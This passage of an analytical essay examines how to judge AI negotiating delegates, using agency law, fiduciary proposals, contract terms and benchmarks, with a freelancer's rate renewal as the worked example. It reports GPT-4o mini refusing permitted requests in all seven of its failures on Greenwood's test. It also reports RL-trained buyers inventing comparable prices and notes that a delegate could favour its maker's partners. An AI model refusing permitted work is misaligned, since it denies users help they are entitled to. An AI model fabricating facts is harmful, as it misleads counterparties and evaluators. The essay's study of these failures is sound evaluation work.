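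The obvious candidates are the companies that build and deploy the delegates. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief that Stanford HAI published in August, argue that these companies should be fiduciaries, meaning that they would owe their users a legal duty of loyalty. They don't expect judges to impose it. An agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent, and a user has no such control over a software company. They therefore want Congress to pass a statute modelled on the 1974 law on employee benefits, under which a company is a fiduciary only to the extent that it performs certain functions. It would start in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare. Companies would have to

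- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions;
- keep the agent from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the users' interests;
- get informed consent before using data from the interaction for anything except the user's instructions; and
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions.

Only the last of these would do much about a gap in the instructions. The others would stop a company from exploiting the designer's silence about her portfolio, but a delegate with no conflicts of interest could still misjudge what it is worth to her. The closest thing to such a law in Congress is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026. It would bar agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense. It was still a discussion draft when the brief came out.

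Lange, writing in business ethics, thinks the duty may already exist. Some fiduciary relationships arise from the facts, without a formal category such as trustee or agent. The test is whether one party has undertaken to act in the other's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. On this view, a developer makes that undertaking by designing an assistant that presents itself as acting for the user and invites the user to depend on it. A disclaimer in the small print doesn't necessarily cancel the undertaking. It is strengthened by the system's purpose, how much personal information the system invites, and how long the company expects people to use it.

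Some AI negotiators fit this account better than others. A general assistant that the designer has used for months before it negotiates her renewal would meet Lange's conditions, but a website that haggles for her once might not. Lange's argument is as much about what developers morally owe their users as about what a court would enforce, and the dispute over earlier proposals to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries also applies to it. Critics doubted that a company could be loyal to its users when its business depends on exploiting them, and they worried that the fiduciary label would crowd out stronger regulation.

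Contract is another route, but companies now use it mostly to protect themselves. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April. None of the four companies accepted a duty of loyalty or care in its consumer terms, even on more expensive plans. The consumer terms also didn't expressly deny that the product was the user's agent, although OpenAI's business agreement and xAI's enterprise terms did. They instead left the risk with the user. Anthropic's, for example, made users responsible for Claude's actions and capped the company's liability at the greater of $100 or six months' payments.

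Companies can accept more than this when customers insist. Software vendors that serve lawyers often agree to act as a law firm's confidential agent, because the law firm could otherwise lose the legal protection for its conversations with clients. Greenwood proposes that companies offering AI agents similarly promise specific, checkable behavior. His draft contract contains duties to act, to be loyal, careful and obedient, and to disclose. A separate file records what the user has authorized, such as a spending limit and a list of approved sellers.

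To test the idea, Greenwood gave both documents to GPT-4o mini, an old, small model, and ran it through 47 scenarios. A stronger model compared each response with a written description of the right behavior. GPT-4o mini passed all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. In all seven failures, it refused something it was allowed to do. For example, when asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, it replied that it could only carry out transactions with specific vendors. It had treated a limit on purchases as a limit on everything, which is also a misreading under section 2.02. A delegate that declines every trivial step, or asks permission for it, is not faithful.

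The results provide much less evidence about loyalty, because only three of the 47 scenarios contained a commission or other conflict of interest that could have tested it. An earlier version of the test counted scenarios without a conflict as passes on loyalty, and Greenwood corrected this by marking them "not applicable". Care was not scored separately, and only one scenario involved negotiating with another party's fiduciary agent. Some of the expected answers are also debatable. For example, the model lost a point for refusing to produce a credit report on a named man for the user to give to a bank, although nothing in the request showed that the man had agreed.

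An evaluator can use the Restatement's test without settling whether anyone can be sued for failing it. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software and instead use it as a specification, a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Ordinary engineering can prevent some of these harms. For example, the interface through which a program places orders can block any order over the limit. Loyalty is harder to engineer because, they find, it is missing from the computer science of agents. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a model could be reasonably good at all three and still favor its developer's partners.

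### Deals A and B under the test

The designer asked for a better rate, and deal B gives her one without worsening her other terms, so the delegate clearly has authority to accept it.

The delegate probably had no authority to sign deal A without asking her. Deal A takes away her portfolio rights and makes her wait longer for payment. The best argument for it is that the rate is the only term she named, and $92 is the highest on offer. But the delegate could have got her a better rate without giving up the portfolio, by taking deal B. Giving up those rights is also not a normal part of asking for a raise, just as releasing legal claims is not a normal part of depositing a cheque. A freelancer usually finds new clients by showing past work, and a reasonable agent would know that. The 60-day wait also conflicts with one natural meaning of "soon".

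If the record showed instead that she had never kept a portfolio and had signed away the same right for three other clients without comment, a delegate might reasonably conclude that she didn't care about it, though it would still have to deal with the 60 days.

| Deal signed without asking | Obedience | Loyalty | Care |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: $92, 60 days, no portfolio rights | Probably a breach | No breach unless the delegate or its maker gained from the deal | Probably a breach, since one question would have settled it |
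| B: $86, other terms unchanged | No breach | Same as for A | No breach if the delegate pushed for more and told her about A |
| C: $84, payment after 15 days | No breach | Same as for A | Same as for B |

The delegate can still breach its duty of care by accepting deal B. If it accepted $86 as the studio's opening offer, a competent negotiator would at least have tried to get more. And if the delegate knew that $92 was available on other terms, she would have wanted to hear about it before it signed, because she might not care about her portfolio at all. If she doesn't, and waiting for payment costs her nothing, deal A is worth $6,000 a year more to her than deal B.

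The test doesn't determine whether B or C is better for the designer. Suppose each extra 30 days' wait for payment costs her $6 an hour, though nothing in the record shows this. Deal C is then worth $7 an hour to her and deal B $6, so a delegate that signs B costs her $1,000 a year without breaching any duty. Deal B would also pass on obedience even if she could have got $86 herself by sending the studio one email.

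## Set a floor: what the principal would have got alone

If the designer could have got $86 by sending the studio one email, a delegate that signs deal B has done its duty but saved her only the trouble of writing that email. To notice this, an evaluator needs a different fidelity baseline, the unassisted counterfactual, which is the outcome the principal would have reached without the delegate. This baseline is a floor, because a delegate that does worse has left its principal worse off than she would have been alone, however well it followed her instructions.

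The calculation is a subtraction:

contribution = (value of the delegate's deal − cost of the principal's time spent on it) − (expected value of the deal she would have reached alone − cost of her time spent on that)

Nobody knows how the designer's own talks would have gone, so the value of the deal she would have reached alone is an expected value, an average weighted by probability. Suppose she would keep her $80 rate with probability 0.4 and get $85 with probability 0.6, with her other terms unchanged. Her average gain is 0.6 × $5, or $3 an hour. She would also spend about five hours reading the draft, deciding what to ask for and chasing replies. At $80 an hour, that costs her $400, or 40 cents for each of the year's 1,000 hours, so her floor drops to $2.60. Similarly, each hour she spends briefing the delegate takes 8 cents an hour off the value of the delegate's deal.

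### What counts as "alone"

Each number in that calculation depends on assumptions about what she would have done.

The 0.4 combines the chance that the studio refuses with the chance that she never asks. Suppose there is a one in five chance that she would sign the renewal without asking. The studio must then agree three times in four when she does ask, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. An evaluator who assumes she would ask gets a floor of $3.75 before costs, while one who knows she hasn't raised the subject in six years might put it at zero. People often use delegates because they dread asking, so assuming they would have asked can deny the delegate credit for the most useful thing it did, which was to ask.

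The evaluator's estimate of what she would have got alone should include any help she would really have used. She might have called a friend in the trade, or pasted the studio's email into a chatbot and asked what to reply. If the estimate leaves that help out, the delegate gets credit for advice she could have had for free.

Charging her time at $80 an hour assumes that she could have sold those five hours. If she would have negotiated on free evenings, the charge should be whatever those evenings are worth to her. Supervising a delegate also takes time, and how much it improves the result depends on the model. In the PRESENT experiment, *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* found that an active user raised Claude Haiku 4.5's payouts by 19.0% but Claude Sonnet 5's by only 1.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

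Finally, the studio may treat a delegate differently from the designer in person. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player's screen labelled the opponents "Human" or "AI", although every player was a person. In mixed groups, those labelled AI earned about 18% less per round. The gap was nearly the same whether the instructions described the AI as acting for itself or for a human. So in this game, a delegate as skilled as its principal would have earned about 18% less than her floor, just because the others knew it was an AI. The designer's loss might be smaller, because her studio has no third player to deal with instead. But players labelled AI also did worse in deals that all three had accepted,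 so exclusion explains only part of the gap.

### Wishes she would have acted on

Unlike the other standards so far, the unassisted counterfactual can take in preferences that nobody has recorded, because the principal would have been negotiating herself. If the studio's draft took away her portfolio rights, the designer would read the clause and object, or accept it and ask for more money. Her deal would reflect what the rights are worth to her, even if she had never put a number on them. It would also reflect wishes she would form only on seeing the draft. Agency law counts only what a reasonable agent could have worked out, while this standard also covers private reasons, such as a plan to leave the studio next year and use the portfolio to find clients.

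This holds only for wishes she would have acted on. If she would have skipped the clause, her attachment to her portfolio does not affect the floor.

Her unstated wishes affect the comparison with the floor only where a deal changes terms she would have kept. Deal A does this, so the evaluator still needs a and p, the costs to her of slower payment and of losing the rights. Deal B differs from what she would have got alone only in the rate, so the evaluator needs neither number. The floor is therefore easiest to use when the delegate has changed only the terms its principal mentioned.

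### Estimating the floor

Nobody can watch the same renewal happen both with and without the delegate, so every floor is an estimate.

Random assignment gives the cleanest estimate of what principals would have got alone. If researchers randomly give half of a few hundred freelancers an AI delegate and let the other half negotiate for themselves, the difference between the two groups' average results is the delegate's effect. This is a group average, so it reveals little about the delegate's effect for any one freelancer. The experiment also needs a group with no AI help at all, which the best-known experiment on the subject did not include.

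In that experiment, reported in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded colored chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what each color was worth to them, so a trade could make both sides richer. Everyone played three games in random order, each with a different kind of help from the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "advisor" suggested a move that the player could change, a "coach" commented on the player's own draft, and a "delegate" moved without asking. Players could ignore the help. Zhu and colleagues measured each group's total gain as a share of the largest gain possible.

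With the delegate available, groups scored 0.084 higher than the unaided figure of 0.537. The advisor added 0.006 and the coach 0.026, but neither gain differed reliably from zero. The delegate's result is suggestive at best, because its p-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after correction for three comparisons. More players preferred the advisor (44%) than the delegate (19%).

But the unaided figure comes from 216 people who had played in an earlier study. Random assignment decided only which kind of AI a group got. Zhu and colleagues checked that recruitment, pay and rules matched, but they warn that comparisons with the earlier group need caution. Their evidence that the delegate beat the other kinds of help is therefore stronger than their evidence that it beat working alone.

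The average gain per player also includes people who had AI help available but didn't use it. Between 28% and 38% of players, depending on the kind of help, never used the AI to propose a trade. For the delegate, Zhu and colleagues divided the average gain per player, 0.028, by the 64.6% who did use it, which gives 0.043 per user. This assumes that non-users gained nothing from other players' delegates, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful because one player's offers change what the other two can earn.

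Another method is to find comparable people who bargained for themselves. *Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2026) did this with a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Some participants wrote instructions for buying and selling AI agents, which they could test as often as they liked before submitting them. Others bargained in person under the same rules. The agents' results were at least as spread out as those between people.

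Imas and colleagues found that the personal characteristics of the people who wrote the agents' instructions explained about 17% of the variation in results, and the text of the instructions about 63%. Better models made little difference. The writer's gender and personality predicted how well an agent did even though the agent had no access to either, and sometimes the effect was the opposite of that in face-to-face bargaining. So someone who haggles badly in person may write excellent instructions, and a good haggler may write poor ones and fall below their own floor. A floor taken from the average human pair would be wrong for both. All the participants had the same goal, to get as much money as possible, so the study doesn't test the effect of unstated wishes, but it does show that the writer matters even without them.

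Matching also fails if the people who bargain for themselves are unusual. In *Choose Your Agent*, players who wanted no AI help in the future were less confident before the games than those who wanted some, and found the games less tiring.

The principal's own past deals avoid that problem because the comparison is with the same person, but they have other problems. Rates in the trade may have risen since, and a file of signed contracts omits the talks that failed and the raises she never asked for. If three earlier renewals all left her portfolio rights intact, she may have defended them, or the studio may never have wanted them.

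That leaves simulation, in which a language model plays the principal negotiating without help. It costs little, and the evaluator can run it hundreds of times to get a range of results. But the model may not bargain as a person would. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the source of the 216 unaided players, GPT-4o played the same chip game. With three kinds of chip, it collected 62% of the possible gain and people collected 59%. But GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave a lot away and that its copies usually accepted, while people proposed trades that looked fair and were refused more often. A simulated designer could likewise get the right rate on average and still react quite differently from the real one to a clause about her portfolio.

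*Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) reports mixed evidence on how well AI negotiations match human ones, and recommends running many simulations and correcting them with a small sample of real people. The designer might simulate a thousand renewals, then ask ten freelancers how their own renewals went.

### A stand-in that leaves the outcome unchanged

A simulated principal needs a test of its own, and Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose one. They consider a group of people who reach a decision through some process, which they call a mechanism, and ask when a model can take one person's place. Requiring the model to say exactly what the person would say is too strict, because some of what people say makes no difference to the decision. It is also too lax, because small errors in single replies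 can add up over a long exchange. They compare results instead:

discrepancy = max over τ and Q of L( E[Q(outcome with the person)], E[Q(outcome with the stand-in)] )

Here τ is the mechanism, Q gives each participant's payoff from an outcome, E is the average over everything that might happen, and L measures how far apart the two sets of payoffs are. The maximum means we judge the representative by its worst case over a chosen range of mechanisms and payoffs. A good representative has a discrepancy near zero. It may write longer or politer emails than the designer if the studio would agree to equally good terms.

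This defines equivalence, which is stricter than a floor needs to be. If the designer would have gained $3 on average and her delegate reliably gains $6, the discrepancy is large, so by this measure the delegate represents her badly. An evaluator who uses the formula for a real negotiation should count only the shortfalls. Jarrett and colleagues intend the formula for simulation and say they are not recommending such models as substitutes for accountable people. The strict version is right for a simulated principal, because a simulation that bargains better than she does sets her floor too high.

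Jarrett and colleagues tested whether language models could stand in for people in groups of three to five in the United Kingdom who were looking for common ground on political questions. Each person wrote an opinion, a language model drafted a joint statement, each person criticized the draft, and the model revised it. Using data from 2,290 people, the researchers trained models to write the criticisms from the question, the person's opinion and the draft, then tested them on people and questions they had not seen. Participants' predicted agreement with the final statement fell markedly when criticisms from models without this training replaced the real ones, but fell little or not at all with the trained models.

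In one case, a participant accepted a wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive the rich abroad. The larger trained model wrote much the same thing. But the participant had already made this point in their opinion, so the model could have taken it from there. The case therefore doesn't show that the model can supply views a participant hasn't stated.

The mechanism can also make the test too easy. Replacing one person's criticism with a stand-in's changed the final statement only slightly, even when the stand-in was poor, probably because the drafting model tends to ignore outliers. Replacing everyone's criticism changed it much more. Similarly, if the studio pays every freelancer from a fixed scale, any delegate will match what the designer would have got. The agreement scores were also another model's predictions, which Jarrett and colleagues describe as a proxy for asking people.

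### Objections to the floor

The floor is low for people who negotiate badly, so a delegate can easily beat a timid principal's record, and its maker can then advertise the improvement. The unfairness may also be systematic. *Communication architecture affects gender differences in negotiation* (Greenberg and Petrie, 2025) notes that women tend to come out of negotiations worse than men, so a floor based on women's past deals is easier for their delegates to beat. An evaluator could instead use the average result of all comparable freelancers, but that isn't what this designer would have got alone, so it can't show whether the delegate helped her. It is better to keep her own floor and also compare the deal with what a skilled advocate could have achieved.

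The floor also includes the principal's own mistakes. If the designer would have signed away her portfolio without reading the clause, a delegate that does the same still passes. An evaluator can correct the most obvious mistakes, but after enough corrections the baseline becomes what she would endorse on reflection, not what she would have got alone.

It is often hard to tell a mistake from a preference. In *Choose Your Agent*, players changed 29% of the trades the advisor proposed, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Groups with the advisor earned less than groups with a delegate. Zhu and colleagues suggest that modest, even swaps may help people build trust. If so, some players were giving up money for goodwill, but the trades alone don't show which players were doing that and which had misjudged the offer.

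The strongest objection to using the principal's unaided result as a floor is that it changes when other people delegate. According to Stanford HAI, buyers whose agent was weaker than the seller's paid around 2% more than buyers whose agent was as good. A person facing a strong agent unaided may do worse than that, or better. In the chip games where delegates were available, players who never used one to make an offer scored 0.218 on average, and players who did scored 0.201. In the earlier study, where nobody had AI, the average was 0.179. Players who used delegates therefore scored above the floor if it is the result when nobody has a delegate, but below it if it is the result of going without one while others delegate. Neither comparison is firm, because the non-users chose not to delegate and may have been better traders.

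The right floor depends on what the evaluator wants to know. The designer can't stop the studio from using a delegate, so to judge whether hers served her, the evaluator should imagine her negotiating alone against the one the studio used. If a strong one would have cut her chance of getting $85 from 0.6 to 0.4, her floor before costs is $2 instead of $3. To judge whether a market full of delegates leaves people better off, the evaluator should compare it with a world in which nobody delegates. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) builds that second floor into a system that acts for several parties at once. The system looks for the best total result under which no participant who delegates gets less than if nobody had delegated. Even so, with more than two parties, a participant can sometimes do better by staying out.

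Game theorists have found a way to improve on a default without estimating it. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider players who tell their representatives to do the best they can but can't predict the outcome. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to those instructions that is certain to leave every player at least as well off as before. Their example is two countries that both want a desert and will fight a ruinous war if both send troops to claim it. Instead, each tells its representative to leave the army at home and to treat a clash of unarmed claims as if it were as bad as the war. The representatives' choices have the same structure as before, so they should make the corresponding choices, but what would have been a war is now only a disagreement. The countries can agree to this even if each expects to win the desert, because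 neither ends up worse off, and both are better off if they would otherwise have gone to war.

This guarantee starts from ordinary delegation, whereas the designer's floor starts from the principal doing the job alone. It also requires that each side can bind its representative on condition that the other does the same, and that the payoffs are known, which they aren't under a vague mandate. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows that such improvements exist in many more games if the players can also promise each other payments. But the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, notes that a party may bargain harder once it knows that a breakdown will do less harm, and that the other side may refuse the improvement for that reason.

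### The three deals against the floor

With the original numbers, and her other terms unchanged if she negotiates alone, the designer's deals compare as follows.

| Deal | Value to her, in dollars an hour | At least her average alone ($3) | At least that average less her time ($2.60) | At least her best result alone ($5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 − a − p | If a + p is at most 9 | If a + p is at most 9.40 | If a + p is at most 7 |
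| B | 6 | Always | Always | Always |
| C | 4 + a/2 | Always | Always | If a is at least 2 |

Deal B clears the floor whatever a and p are, and it beats even the $85 she might have got alone. Deal C always beats what she would have got alone on average, but she had a 60% chance of getting $85 alone, and C beats $85 only if she cares enough about being paid early.

A single result below the floor proves little. A delegate that came back with $82 and no other changes would have fallen a dollar short of her average, but it might have been negotiating in one of the four cases in ten where she would have got nothing. If its average over 50 renewals were still below the floor, it would be hard to blame bad luck.

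Signing deal A without asking her was probably a breach of duty under agency law, whatever she turned out to want, but the deal still meets the floor if a and p are small enough, because it leaves her better off than negotiating alone. It can also meet the floor when a better deal was available. If a and p add up to 8, deal A is worth $4 an hour to her, $1 more than her average alone, but the delegate that signed it passed up deal B, which was worth $6.

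## Set a ceiling: what a skilled advocate could have got

A delegate can easily beat the floor and still fail to get most of the available money. Deal B is worth $6 an hour to the designer, twice what she would have averaged alone, but that is less impressive if the studio would have paid her $10 more. To measure how much a delegate missed, an evaluator needs a ceiling, and there are two options.

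The best achievable outcome is the best deal for the principal that the counterparty would have accepted. Calculating it requires knowing the counterparty's secret limit. The advocate benchmark is the outcome that a competent expert, who also wouldn't know the limit, would have reached for the same principal with the same information as the delegate.

Either one can supply the best value in the normalised score, the formula that gave deal B 0.5 when A, B and C were the only possible deals. The score is still the gain over the reservation value divided by the largest possible gain, but the best deal can now be one that nobody proposed. Dividing this way makes scores comparable across negotiations. A $2 raise from a studio that would have gone no higher scores 1, while a $6 raise from a studio that would have added $20 scores 0.3. If the two sides have no bargaining range, the formula doesn't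 work, and the evaluator should instead check that the delegate walked away.

### Why full information is too strict

Suppose the delegate knows only that the studio's maximum rate lies between $80 and $100, with every figure equally likely. Her other terms stay the same, and the delegate can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand of x dollars. The studio accepts if its maximum is at least x, which has a probability of (100 − x) ÷ 20, and the designer then gains x − 80. So

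expected gain = (x − 80) × (100 − x) ÷ 20

A demand of $84 has an expected gain of $3.20, because the studio will probably accept but the raise is small. A demand of $96 has the same expected gain, because the raise is large but the studio will probably refuse. The best demand is $90, with an expected gain of $5. A negotiator who knew the studio's maximum would demand exactly that and gain $10 on average, so even a delegate that plays perfectly without knowing it gets only half as much.

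Single results can mislead even more. If the studio's maximum is $88, the $90 demand fails and the delegate scores 0. A timid delegate that asked for $82 scores 0.25, although its demand was worth only $1.80 on average.

Averaging the scores from many negotiations doesn't solve the problem. If the delegate demands a raise of g dollars, its average score is (g ÷ 20) × ln(20 ÷ g), which is highest when g is about 7.36. A delegate maximizing this average would therefore ask for about $87.36 and average 0.37, while the $90 demand averages 0.35. But the lower demand would give the designer an expected raise of only $4.65 an hour. The evaluator can avoid this by dividing the total gains across all the negotiations by the total available.

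In real talks the studio also makes offers, which reveal something about its limit. How far an expert could improve on $5 depends on how the studio behaves, which is hard to know unless the evaluator designed that behavior.

### A counterparty with known rules

*TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has delegates buy or sell a single item over several rounds against a simulated counterparty, which has a hidden limit, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). Fixed formulas decide what the counterparty offers and accepts. Typically it moves about a quarter of the way from its last offer towards its limit each time, though some versions concede less to a delegate that has just conceded quickly. A language model puts these decisions into words but can't change them. Every delegate meets the same counterparties, so differences in results come from the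 delegates.

Because the rules are fixed, the researchers can compute how well a very good negotiator would do. Their reference policy is given the formulas and how often each kind of counterparty occurs, but not which kind it is facing. After each offer, it updates its estimate of the counterparty's hidden limit, urgency and stance using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. It chooses each move by working out the best decision in the last round, then in the round before, and so on back to the start. It has an advantage over a real delegate because it is given labels for the counterparty's tone and posture and doesn't have to infer them from messages. It is close to the advocate benchmark, though Zhang and colleagues stress that it is "not a claim of human-optimal negotiation".

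They report results against both ceilings. Claude Opus 4.6 took 69% of the bargaining range, its score against the best achievable outcome and the highest of 13 models. It got 76% of what the reference policy got, slightly behind GLM-5.1 at 77%. GPT-4o mini managed 22%, worse than the 43% for a crude rule that concedes 30% of the remaining distance to its own limit at every offer. Dividing Opus's two figures suggests that the reference policy took about nine-tenths of the range. Not knowing the secret limit therefore mattered much less than in the one-demand example, probably because this counterparty gives so much away over several rounds. A studio that says "take it or leave it" would be a harder case.

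The share of talks that ended in a deal was a poor guide to skill. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the negotiations in which a deal was possible, more than any other model, but took only 52% of the bargaining range. A third of the test negotiations had no bargaining range, and 12 of the 13 models never signed a deal in those.

To find out why some delegates fell short, the researchers gave them extra information. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the reference policy when it was told the counterparty's limit, urgency and stance, but giving it only the best possible estimate of those values closed about 1% of the gap. GPT-4o mini barely improved even with the true values, so its problem was using the information. Holding both models to the best achievable outcome would be unfair to Opus 4.7 in a way that it wouldn't be to GPT-4o mini, because Opus 4.7 would be marked down for not knowing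 the counterparty's private information.

In a version with costs and resale values, Zhang and colleagues did add up the profits before dividing. Across 192 purchases, Opus 4.6 missed out on 29% of the feasible profit and GPT-4o mini on 80%. In all these tests, price is the only thing at stake, so the delegate knows exactly what its principal wants. The results measure bargaining skill, but they don't show how a delegate would handle the designer's portfolio.

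### How far training raised the scores

If delegates fall short of a ceiling, the ceiling may be too high, or the delegates may not be good enough yet. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, found a lot of room for improvement. They trained a small model with a method they call SocialRL in six settings, two of them adapted from Microsoft's SocialReasoning-Bench. After each negotiation, the model received a single score for the outcome, and the training made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

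In the Marketplace setting, where the model buys from a seller, that score is the normalised score with the seller's secret limit as the ceiling. Contracts with several terms have no single price range, so for a job contract with five terms, the researchers listed all of the roughly 10,000 possible agreements and found the one under which the worse-off party did best. They made the score change fastest around that agreement, because a result that is excellent when the two sides want opposite things can be mediocre when their wishes are mostly compatible. This method requires knowing both sides' utility functions.

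| | Marketplace | Job contract | Average of six settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, untrained | 0.174 | 0.479 | 0.389 |
| Small model, trained for each setting | 0.838 | 0.594 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.590 | 0.708 |

Most of the untrained buyer's losses came from mistakes that any competent human would avoid. It revealed its limit in 62% of its opening messages, and its first offer averaged 96% of that limit. After training, it almost never revealed the limit, and its first offer averaged 36% of it. In a similar setting based on Craigslist listings, the buyer's target for one item was $209 and the seller was asking $275. The untrained model opened at $209 and paid $275. The trained one opened at $150, turned down $250 and bought the item for $190.

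As a side effect of the training, the buyers began to cite prices for comparable items. The Craigslist setting supplies no such prices, so they had invented at least some of them. The score counted only the outcome, so it didn't discourage this. A competent expert wouldn't need to invent prices, and an evaluator who builds an advocate benchmark from a trained model should check that its results don't depend on fabrication.

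Skill was also specific to the kind of negotiation. The model trained in Marketplace scored 0.371 on the job contract, worse than with no training. The designer's renewal is more like the job contract than a purchase, so an evaluator should compare her delegate with an expert in freelance contracts, even if an expert haggler is easier to find. The evaluator should also date the benchmark, because the standard for competence has been rising quickly, at least for price. GPT-5.1 scored 0.767 in Marketplace and GPT-5.5 scored 0.985.

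### Estate agents who sell their own homes

Real negotiations come with no list of rules, so an evaluator has to estimate the advocate benchmark from what skilled people achieve. Estate agents are an unusually clean example because they sell homes for clients and sometimes sell their own, with the same skill and knowledge of the market. *Market Distortions when Agents are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2005) found that, after adjusting for many characteristics of the houses, agents' own homes sold for about 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market about 9.5 days longer.

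Their data covered 98,000 sales in suburban Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. According to *Do Real Estate Agents Exploit their Information Advantage?*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the selling agent usually keeps 1.5% of the price after splitting the commission with the buyer's agent and the firm. An extra 3.7% on a $300,000 house is $11,100, and the agent would keep about $167 of it. Nine more days of advertising and viewings may well cost more than that, so an agent has good reason to tell a client to accept an early offer. A delegate whose maker earned a fee for each completed deal would have a similar reason to settle.

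Some of the gap may exist because clients are in more of a hurry than agents selling their own homes. A family that has already bought its next home, for example, may want a quick sale. Selling for 3.7% less could then be faithful service, even if the family never mentioned the hurry. But Levitt and Syverson also found a larger gap where agents knew more relative to their clients. That is hard to explain by clients' impatience alone, and is what we would expect if agents exploit their knowledge.

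A similar comparison could be made for an AI model, using its maker's own contracts in place of house sales. If a company uses the same model to buy its office supplies and to bargain for its customers, an evaluator could compare the two sets of results. The evaluator would also need to check that the company and its customers were equally hurried.

### The "better deal" test in malpractice suits

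When a client sues a lawyer over a badly negotiated contract, the court has to ask what a skilled advocate could have got. The leading case in California is *Viner v. Sweet*, which the state's Supreme Court decided in 2003. Michael Viner and his wife, Deborah Raffin Viner, had founded an audiobook company. In 1997 they sold much of their stock and gave up their jobs there, under contracts that their lawyer, Charles Sweet, helped negotiate. Sweet knew they wanted to go on working in film and television. He led them to believe that they could still use their celebrity contacts for that work, but the contracts didn't clearly allow it.

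The Viners sued over this and six other flaws, and a jury awarded them about $13.3 million. An appeal court reduced the award to $8.1 million but agreed that they didn't need to prove the buyer would have accepted better terms. It reasoned that a negotiation can go so many ways that jurors would face a "nearly infinite array of 'what-ifs'".

The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision. A client must show that, without the lawyer's negligence, a better result was more likely than not. The client can do this by showing either that the other side would have agreed to better terms (the "better deal" scenario) or that not signing would have left the client better off (the "no deal" scenario). The court answered the objection about what-ifs by saying that any claim about a cause compares what happened with something that didn't. The Viners also complained that they would need testimony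 from the buyer, by then their adversary, but the court answered that circumstantial evidence would be enough. *Better Deal or No Deal* (Palmeri, Hardy and Irby, 2013) reports that Colorado's Supreme Court also requires proof of a better deal or no deal.

An evaluator can estimate the studio's limit from the same kind of evidence: what it pays its other freelancers, whether it accepted $86 within the hour or only after a week of argument, and whether it had anyone else who could do the work. This won't establish the limit exactly, but the studio will usually never reveal it.

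Under the legal test, a client whose lawyer was negligent recovers nothing if the other side would never have moved. That is sensible for damages, but an evaluator should also record carelessness that caused no loss. A delegate that accepted the first offer from a studio with nothing more to give will probably do the same with one that would have offered more.

The test is also all-or-nothing, with the cutoff at 50%. Suppose there was a 45% chance that a careful negotiator would have got the designer another $4 an hour. She would lose in court, but if the chance were 55%, she could recover the whole $4. An evaluator can instead multiply the $4 by the probability, which gives a loss of $1.80 an hour in the first case and $2.20 in the second.

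### How the ceiling moves with the designer's unstated wishes

Both ceilings depend on what the designer wants, including what she never said. The first is the best achievable outcome, calculated from her true values for a (the cost to her of slower payment) and p (the cost to her of losing the rights), even if nobody knew them during the talks. The second is what a skilled advocate could have got by working from the file and filling its gaps as a good professional would.

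Suppose the studio would pay up to $90 if she keeps the rights and up to $96 if she gives them up, with payment after 30 days either way. Her best achievable gain is the larger of 10 and 16 − p dollars, so she should sell the rights only if p is less than 6. If waiting costs her nothing (a = 0), the three deals score as follows.

| Cost of losing the rights (p) | Best achievable gain | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C |
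|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $16, rights sold | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| $3 | $13, rights sold | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| $6 | $10, either way | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| $12 | $10, rights kept | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Deal B is the same contract in every row and always worth $6 to her. Its score still rises from 0.375 to 0.6, because the more she values her portfolio, the less she could have gained by selling it. Deal A drops from the best of the three to no better than the present terms. With a ceiling, then, the evaluator still has to know p, even to score deal B, which doesn't touch the portfolio. Against the floor, B's result was the same whatever p was.

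Now suppose that a competent expert who didn't know the studio's limits would have got her $87 with the rights kept, a gain of $7. Her average alone was $3. The evaluator can then measure how much of the distance between the two the delegate covered:

share = (value obtained − floor) ÷ (advocate − floor) = (6 − 3) ÷ (7 − 3) = 0.75

A delegate that signs B has given her three quarters of the gain she would have got from hiring the expert, before the expert's fee. The share can exceed 1, because the expert is only competent and a delegate may do better. The share is useless when an expert would have added very little, because a difference of a few cents would then change it a lot.

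### Should the advocate be able to ask?

The expert in that example kept the portfolio rights without asking whether the designer cared about them. A good expert might have asked. If she had said they were worth nothing to her, the expert could have sold them and perhaps reached $93, again $3 short of the studio's limit. The advocate's gain would then be $13, and deal B would cover only (6 − 3) ÷ (13 − 3), or 0.3, of the distance. If she had said that losing them would cost her $12 an hour, the expert would have kept them, and the figure would still be 0.75.

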